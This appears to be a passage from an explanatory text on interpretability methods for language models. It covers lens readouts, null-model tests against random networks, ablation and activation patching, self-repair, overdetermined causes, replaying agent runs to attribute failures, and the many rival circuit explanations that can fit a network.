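word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the model's word-scoring table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

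In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence.

The slopes make the Jacobian lens more causal than a probe, but they are averages over other prompts. If "casual" appears in the readout for the vacation loan, activations like this one tend to make the model more likely to write "casual", but they may not have made it more likely to refuse this loan. To show that a readout affected the output in a particular run, Gurnee and colleagues had to intervene. For example, they replaced the "soccer" part of an activation with an equal amount of "rugby", and the model then named rugby as the sport it had thought of.

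A readout can point to something real even when its own direction has no effect, so someone who tests only that direction may wrongly dismiss the readout. In *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, Bhatia, Blank and Nanda (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B for the lowest common multiple of two numbers. The lens gave "gcd", for greatest common divisor, on every such question they tried. This suggested that the model multiplied the numbers and divided by their greatest common divisor, which for 27 and 90 gives 2,430 / 9 = 270. The lens's direction for "gcd" was not causal. The researchers then averaged activations from problems that shared the same divisor to find directions for the divisor's value. Replacing 9 with 3 along those directions changed the model's answer to 810, which is 2,430 / 3.

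Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the lens, reached a similar view in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). He considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. He expects it to miss concepts that have no single word in the vocabulary and to produce false positives. One reader replied with a test on a model that silently followed hints. The lens detected this with a score of 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based only on word frequencies in the transcript. The gap was too small to meet the standard the reader had set beforehand.

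### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon with MRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity was significantly related to the task. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 600 tests on pure noise should produce about 30 significant results.

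Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised), repeated the demonstration with Google's language model BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations. Several summary measures of these activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences not used to train it, although the randomized network had learned nothing about films or language.

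The correlations and the probe succeeded for different reasons. Méloux and colleagues deliberately didn't correct the correlations for multiple tests, and they expect most of them to disappear after such a correction. The probe can succeed without luck, because a random network still turns the same word into the same starting numbers each time. Sentences containing "wonderful" therefore produce different activations from sentences containing "awful", and a probe can learn this difference, which was already present in the text.

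Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared, which suggests that representing each word consistently was enough to produce features with good labels.

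The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on word t. A feature that is active only on "vacation" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words. An investigator whose "vacations" feature is active only on the word "vacation" has learned little more than that the word was in the application.

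Korznikov and colleagues held either an autoencoder's directions or its encoder at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's facts through the autoencoder's features. One restricted version could still adjust its directions slightly, so some of its success may reflect learning. Still, anyone who cites such scores as proof that an autoencoder has captured the model's concepts should also report what a random one achieves.

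### Testing against a null model

Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing any finding with a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a number that measures the strength of the finding, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Choose a null model, for example the same network with random weights.
3. Make B different versions of it and repeat the whole analysis on each, including fitting a new probe.
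4. Count the null results that are at least as strong as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong) / (B + 1)

If the real model were no different from the B null models, its result would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 results, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the real result.

With 20 null models (B = 20), the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null model gives a result at least as strong as the real one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Searching through many layers requires more null models. A simple correction for testing 12 layers divides the threshold by 12, so no layer can pass with fewer than 239 null models.

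Méloux and colleagues applied the test with B = 100. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment even though this test, on 1,000 sentences, was too weak to confirm it. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

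Their third experiment used a small Pythia model and the names of places. A probe on the word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes did somewhat better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But most of the geographic information that a probe finds in this model's later layers was already in the embeddings.

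A null model rules out only the explanation it was built to represent:

| Null model | What a stronger real result shows |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the finding |
| Layers random, word embeddings kept | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | Training in that block matters |
| Partly trained version of the model | Later training strengthened the property |
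| Labels shuffled among the examples | The activations are related to the labels, beyond what a flexible probe finds in noise |
| Activations rotated at random | The finding depends on particular neurons and not just on the layer as a whole |

Passing such a test doesn't show that the decision depends on what the probe measures. In the invented layer with the two numbers d and c, training might have produced a very accurate measure of casualness that no random network would match. The probe would pass easily, even though the wording had no effect on the decision. Several incompatible accounts of the mechanism could also pass. Méloux and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than false positives, and a later section discusses it.

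### Readable patterns in latent reasoning

Some experimental models reason without writing words. At each step, called a latent thought, the model's activations are fed back in as its next input. When a model called Coconut had to follow links through a graph, researchers had found that its latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible routes and then narrow to those leading to the target, as in a methodical search. In another model, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

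Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 small and compared them with controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed learned inputs. It showed the same search pattern, so the feedback could not have produced it. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and its pattern ran in the opposite direction. In arithmetic, the control without feedback contained correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI did.

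The researchers also removed the thoughts and measured how often the models still answered correctly:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

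Coconut's latent thoughts contained an easily readable search pattern, but the model solved the graph task almost as well without them. In arithmetic, Coconut and CODI relied heavily on their latent thoughts, while the model with mixed-up training did better without them. Any single answer to whether latent thoughts are "real reasoning" would therefore be wrong for some combination of model and task.

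Thoughts that a model doesn't need may still influence it. Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified parts of Coconut's latent thoughts. Its answers on the graph task changed much more often when they amplified the parts to which its performance was most sensitive than when they amplified random parts. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. These were small models with six latent thoughts each, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

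### What the tools leave out

An explanation built from features covers only the part of an activation that the features reconstruct. The usual measure is the explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

The fully trained autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues studied explained 85% of the variance in real activations, leaving 15% without a label. Heap and colleagues also measured how much worse the model predicted text when its activations were replaced with their reconstructions, and divided this by the drop in performance when the activations were replaced with zeros. A low ratio is reassuring about text in general, but it is an average, so the error on a single loan application could still be large.

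The part of an activation that an explanation leaves out may matter even if it is small. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped one concept for another by changing only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed only the remainder.

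The lens leaves out much more than an autoencoder does. At any layer, the part of the activations it can express in a few words accounts for at most 10% of their variance. When that part was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. A decision that depends on such automatic processing might not show up in the readout.

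Anthropic's attribution graphs, the method behind its 2025 finding about how Claude adds 36 and 59, explicitly mark what is missing. A graph traces how the words of a prompt activate features, how those features activate others, and how the last of them affect the output. Error nodes represent whatever the features fail to reconstruct. These nodes affect later parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

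The completeness score is the share of the input to a graph's nodes that comes from features or words rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or words. The completeness score is then 80%, but if the route from the prompt to the output has three such steps, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. Anthropic therefore also calculates a stricter replacement score, which measures this end-to-end share.

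At each position, a language model draws more information from some earlier words than from others. The graphs take that selection as given, so neither score covers how the model makes it. If casual wording led Gemma to draw more on the word "vacation" and less on the applicant's credit score, a graph of the refusal could trace the effect of "vacation" without showing that the casual wording had increased that effect.

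## Testing a suspected cause by changing it

The direct way to test whether casual wording led Gemma to refuse the vacation loan is to change only the wording and run the model again. An investigator can do the same with a sentence in the model's reasoning, an activation, or one step of an agent's run. The right comparison, and the conclusion a positive result supports, depend on which of these the investigator changes.

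| Change | Compare | A difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| An input, or a concept in it | The original, the edited version, and an equally large edit that leaves the suspected cause alone | This input or concept affects the decision in cases like those tested |
| A step in the written reasoning | Fresh continuations of the text with the step and of the text without it | Having this step in the text makes the answer more or less likely |
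| An activation | The normal run, the edited run, and runs with the same edit to other components | The output depends on this component under this kind of edit |
| A step in an agent's run | Replays with the step altered and replays from the same point with it unaltered | Altering this step changes how the run tends to end |

### Making the change

Changing a concept such as casual wording is harder than changing a number on a form, because someone has to rewrite the text and may alter other things too. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) make the assumptions behind such an edit explicit. They add two things to the model under study: a causal model of how concepts affect one another, and a function that turns a set of concepts into an input. They tried this on classifiers of face photographs, where raising a person's age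 might also turn their hair grey. The quality of the explanation depends on both additions. For the loan, a useful control is a rewrite that changes as many words as the formal version but stays casual. If it changes the decision as often as the formal version does, the formality of the wording is not the explanation.

An investigator can test a reasoning step by resampling continuations, as Du and colleagues did. A replacement step should differ from the original only in what is being tested. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim shifted by 23 to 93 percentage points when only this label changed.

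Inside the network, an ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, its average value, or its output on an unrelated text. Activation patching instead copies the output from a carefully matched second input. For example, the investigator runs the model on the formal application, saves one layer's activations, and copies them into a run on the casual one. If the probability of refusal falls, that layer carries some of the information that differs between the two applications and affects the decision.

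### How many runs

With the randomness switched off, one run of each version is enough, provided the computer reproduces its results exactly, which a company's hosted model may not. With randomness on, the investigator is comparing two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between them at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

runs, where p is the average of the two rates. For rates near 50%, that is 16 runs per version to detect a difference of 50 percentage points, 100 runs for 20 points and 400 for 10.

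The formula applies to rewritten applications, reasoning steps and agent replays. With about 50 continuations from each point, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, an investigator can reliably detect a change from 36% to 64% but will usually miss a change of 10 percentage points.

Activation edits need repeating with different replacements, even when the model isn't random, because the result depends on the replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. They replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. Averaging over the 15 replacements worked well as an ablation, but the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

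### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary for an output if the output would not have occurred without it. It is sufficient if adding it would have produced the output. With X for the cause, Y for the output, 1 for present and 0 for absent, the probabilities are

necessity = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
sufficiency = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

An investigator tests whether a suspected cause is necessary by removing it from a run in which the output occurred, and whether it is sufficient by adding it to a run in which the output did not occur. The two tests can give opposite results.

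Suppose a lender's model refuses any application that asks for a vacation loan (A) or uses casual wording (B). The table compares this model with one that refuses only if both are present, and with one that adds a point to a risk score for each.

| Edit | Refuses if A or B | Refuses if A and B | Risk score A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present, no change | refused | refused | 2 |
| Remove A | refused | approved | 1 |
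| Remove B | refused | approved | 1 |
| Remove both | approved | approved | 0 |
| Start with neither, add A | refused | approved | 1 |
| Start with neither, add B | refused | approved | 1 |

The first model refuses a casually worded application for a vacation loan even if either the purpose or the wording is changed. It approves the loan when both are changed. An investigator who tested each factor separately and stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Either factor is sufficient for refusal, so neither is necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination. The second model refuses only when both factors are present.

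Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on neural networks systematically misses overdetermining causes because it relies on removing components one at a time. The number of tests grows quickly when components are removed in combination. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (parallel units in its attention layers), which form 10,296 pairs and far more larger groups. Mueller also recommends activating each component in runs where it is normally inactive. In the table, adding A or B alone reveals, without testing pairs, an effect that removing either one does not.

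Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a matching result for circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a behaviour. Removal tests fully recover "and" relationships but not "or" relationships. Restoration tests, which put normal activations back into a disrupted run, do the reverse. Both fully recover additive relationships. The researchers combined the tests to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. Removing one "or" connection barely affected the output, which is unsurprising because they had sorted the connections partly by that criterion. More informatively, the "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from parts with the same function, as expected of backups.

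It is less clear how often true overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The connections in GPT-2 small are some evidence that overdetermination occurs, but only in a small model on simple tasks.

### Networks that repair themselves

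Researchers have better evidence of a related problem, in which a backup becomes active only after the main component is removed. McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. Some other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

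Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

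Some of the compensation also happens during normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, and that the amount it cancels depends on how much the previous layer contributed. So if an investigator reduces one layer's contribution, the next layer removes less, and the measured effect understates what the first layer had added.

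An investigator can stop later components from compensating by holding them at their values from the original run while ablating the suspected component. This measures the suspected component's direct effect, which helps identify which component was responsible for the output in the original run, but it leaves out any influence that passed through the later components. Ordinary ablation instead shows what the network would have done without the component.

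Self-repair also makes it unsafe to join separate results into a causal chain. Mueller borrows an example in which a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. It doesn't follow that the boulder saved the hiker, who would have lived if it had never fallen. Likewise, an early component may affect a later one that affects the output, even though removing the early component leaves the output unchanged. An investigator who wants to claim that the first step in a chain affects the last has to test that effect directly.

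### Edits that create unnatural states

An edit can also change the output by putting the network in a state it never normally reaches. Mueller describes two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages puts them at its centre, so even an apparently neutral edit may disrupt the rest of the network. Amplifying a signal forty times, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, carries a similar risk. Editing inputs can cause the same problem, for example by producing an application with a combination of facts that no real applicant would have.

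The choice of replacement can even reverse a result. Language models rescale their activations before scoring words, so if an ablation shrinks the total, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head on the words where it contributed most. This amplification occurred on 90.66% of those words when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, 98.75% with its average output and 100% with zeros. For another head, which directly supported the correct word, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised that word's score. An investigator should therefore report the replacement used, and trust a result more if it holds for several replacements.

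The choice of measure also matters. A patch may greatly change the relative scores of two answers without changing which one the model gives. In a loan decision, the change in scores helps locate a mechanism, but the applicant needs to know whether the decision changed.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch only the part of an activation that represents one concept. They can use training to find a direction whose replacement changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing such a direction can have the intended effect even when the direction doesn't represent anything the network normally uses.

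Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third normally passes x to the output. Take a run with x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the state from x = 3, where h = (3, 0, 3), but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The two states differ by 2 in the first number and 0 in the second, so the patch adds the average difference, 1, to each. This gives h = (2, 1, 1) and an output of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network now behaves as if x were 3, although the patch did not change the third number.

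Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to Mary, and the researchers tried to make it name John instead. Patching one component along a learned direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire component strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Even the full direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, so counting changed answers would have shown almost no effect.

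Makelov and colleagues called this an illusion. The component could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they thought this unlikely because their results suggested that similar directions would exist in almost any such component between two communicating parts of a network. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can be evidence of real causal structure.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask instead how much of an effect the network produces by itself. Their reference is the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If a state splits into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching those parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one small model reading a film review, patching a learned direction just before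 the output had three times the effect of patching the whole state, so patching the rest must have had about minus two times that whole-state effect.

Much of this excess came from the training goal. A common goal is to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours directions that leave out the opposing part. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess just before the output disappeared. A larger effect from a learned patch is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence that the patch captures the concept. An excess doesn't prove that the direction is wrong either. Makelov and colleagues found another direction that they judged faithful, and patching it also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%.

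Patching the whole state at one place is also an imperfect reference because it misses overdetermining causes. If another place in the network is enough to produce the output, the patch may have no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also measuring what each place adds when they patch it together with one other place.

### One decision or the average

If a patch lowers the refusal rate on 100 applications from 60% to 50%, it may have turned ten refusals into approvals and changed nothing else, or turned thirty refusals into approvals and twenty approvals into refusals. The average effect is the same, but a refused applicant would have had a one-in-six chance of a different decision in the first case and a one-in-two chance in the second. The average measures the effect of an intervention, but the applicant is asking a counterfactual question about one decision. Averages can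 also hide variation within a single component, as Rushing and Nanda found when self-repair differed greatly between words.

To explain one decision, the investigator has to change the suspected cause in that case. If the model is deterministic and the record is complete, rerunning the same application with only the wording changed shows whether the wording was necessary for that refusal. The investigator still has to change several factors together, because the refusal may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one factor was enough to produce it.

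If the decision was partly random, even unlimited reruns may not settle it. As with Llama's mortgage refusals, the two refusal rates give only a range for the probability that the change would have reversed the decision. With p₁ for the casual version's rate and p₀ for the formal version's, this probability lies between

max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁)  and  min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

For rates of 60% and 40%, the range is 33% to 100%, and more runs don't narrow it. Reusing the original random seed gives a single answer, but that answer depends partly on how the software uses the random numbers, because the same numbers may select different words once the wording has changed. The investigator can still report that casual wording raised this applicant's chance of refusal by 20 percentage points.

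### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's failed run is also a single event, and reading the log cannot show whether a suspicious step caused the failure or merely preceded it. To test the step, an investigator restores the agent and its surroundings to the moment before it, changes the step, and lets the agent continue. Published methods differ in what they count as success:

- *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success.
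- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent take the step again at random and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its only tests used artificial systems with known causes.
- REFLECT, a 2026 method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, adds a message that repairs the suspected step and reruns the agent. As controls, it also tries messages with no repair and repairs to the wrong step.

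These controls matter because a failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning the agent without guidance repaired 6.90% of failures. If every attempt had that chance of success, counting a step as responsible whenever at least one of five attempts succeeded would wrongly implicate a harmless step about 30% of the time (1 − 0.931⁵). ReplayRCA therefore compares each changed action with a replay of the original action from the same restored point, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

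A successful repair shows that a change at this step could have made the run succeed, but the failure may have begun at a different step. An agent might recover from an early mistake if someone gives it an excellent instruction much later. ReplayRCA's scoring gives credit for a change that works, whether or not the change is at the earliest cause.

Replay takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in LongRCA Bench averaged 156 steps, so changing each step of such a run once and rerunning everything after it would take about 12,000 steps. Running each version 100 times would take about 1.2 million. An investigator therefore has to choose a few suspected causes from the log first, and any other cause goes untested. Replay may also improve accuracy only modestly. Reruns added three points in Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant tests.

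*AgenTracer* (2025) completes most of this work in advance. It used replays and planted faults to label failed runs, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the labels. On the Who&When failures, this model outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. But when the trained model diagnoses a new failure, it predicts the cause from the log, and the investigator still needs a replay to test that prediction.

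A replay is informative only if it restores everything that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. Because comparing the copies with each other did not reveal the error, an investigator should first replay the run unedited and compare it with the original. In this experiment the final results still matched every time, and nobody has measured how much such differences affect agents run by language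 models.

The investigator also has to decide whether to restore the agent's surroundings or only its record of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. The agents succeeded on 58.9% of bugs when they began each one from correctly repaired code, and on 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its history while leaving the file deleted tests only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to start the replay before the deletion.

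## Checking whether other explanations fit equally well

Suppose an investigator removes a group of neurons from Gemma and the vacation loan goes from refused to approved. The neurons might detect casual wording, or supply a constant signal that every refusal needs, whatever the application contains. Both explanations predict the result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it affects the output) from its causal role (the operation it performs). They recommend establishing a role with an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results.

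*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. If the selected neurons carried information about a particular capital, replacing their activations with those from a question about a different capital should also have reduced the preference. It barely did, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The selected neurons therefore appear to supply a constant signal, which the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed.

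An investigator can run a test like this only after thinking of both explanations. To find out how many explanations can fit, researchers have studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

### A tiny network with thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each between its inputs and output. The researchers wanted to know which simpler logical steps it used and where. A network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

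They tried two common strategies. One was to look for circuits by deleting neurons and connections and keeping every smaller network that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit by splitting its activations into a low range, read as 0, and a high range, read as 1.

An invented circuit shows how this can produce more than one reading. It has two neurons and an output:

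h₁ = a + b,  h₂ = max(0, 2(a + b) − 1),  y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the high range starts at 1 for h₁ and 3 for h₂, then h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "a and b", and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". If it starts at 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, the two neurons swap roles and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both readings are correct in every row.

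The other strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and tests it by swapping activations between runs. In the invented circuit, suppose we copy h₁ from a run with both inputs at 1 into a run with both at 0. Then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so y = 6, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. We would expect this output if h₁ computes "or", because the swap would make "or" true and leave "and" false. If h₁ computed "and", the swap would make "and" true and leave "or" false, so the output should be 0. The swap therefore rules out the reading that h₁ computes "and". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which a network's output matches the algorithm's.

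Neither strategy led to a single answer in the trained network. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total. They also used swaps to test two of the 56 possible algorithms, and found 159 placements in the network that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. Two incompatible candidates can both pass because the researcher chooses which neurons to swap, and what output counts as a success, based on the candidate being tested.

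Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models could behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

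### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ from those they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the John and Mary task that Makelov and colleagues also used. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits in their main example had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, which is 4.1% of all the connections in either. When run alone, each circuit ranked the right name above the other every time.

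Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained, so the circuits were not simply spares for each other. Either the 96 shared connections were important, or other parts of the network interfered with the remaining circuit. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections. When they excluded any one of the three, the search still found other good circuits.

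Yavuz found competing explanations within a single group of neurons. The questions in this experiment took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, the models often answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of these neurons. Copying all 12 reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

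Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation, in which case they are not competing explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their method, they trained small networks that used two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. An investigator who finds two different-looking circuits should therefore test each one on the cases that produced the other before treating them as competing explanations.

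### Mappings that are too flexible

The XOR search assigned each step to particular neurons. In larger networks, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers transform the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap part of the result between runs, and reverse the transformation. They usually train the map to make the swaps succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between an algorithm and a network can be as complicated as necessary, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, and every swap of activations will succeed. The theorem assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and has some activation pattern that leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, carry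 out the algorithm itself, and supply activations that make the network give the right answer. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

The problem appeared in experiments even when the networks could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the John and Mary task to Pythia models with random weights, with 100% accuracy on the swaps. When they restricted the map to linear functions, its accuracy followed the model's real ability much more closely as training progressed. A flexible map also had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Testing on new names and on a null model can therefore expose a map that computes the answer itself instead of finding it in the network.

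Restricting the map to linear functions is reasonable only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Researchers may miss a real mechanism if the map is too simple, and they will find any mechanism they propose if it is too flexible.

### When one explanation is best

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the problem in a general form. An investigator starts by making three choices:

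- the queries q that the explanation should answer about the network N, such as "what is the output if this neuron is set to 1?", with weights μ for how much each query counts
- the set of admissible explanations e, such as all circuits or all linear maps
- the measure D of the error between the network's answer q(N) and the explanation's answer S_e(q).

The expected error of an explanation is then

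L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(q(N), S_e(q)) ]

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the investigator agreed in advance to ignore. That explanation may still be poor, because even the lowest error can be high.

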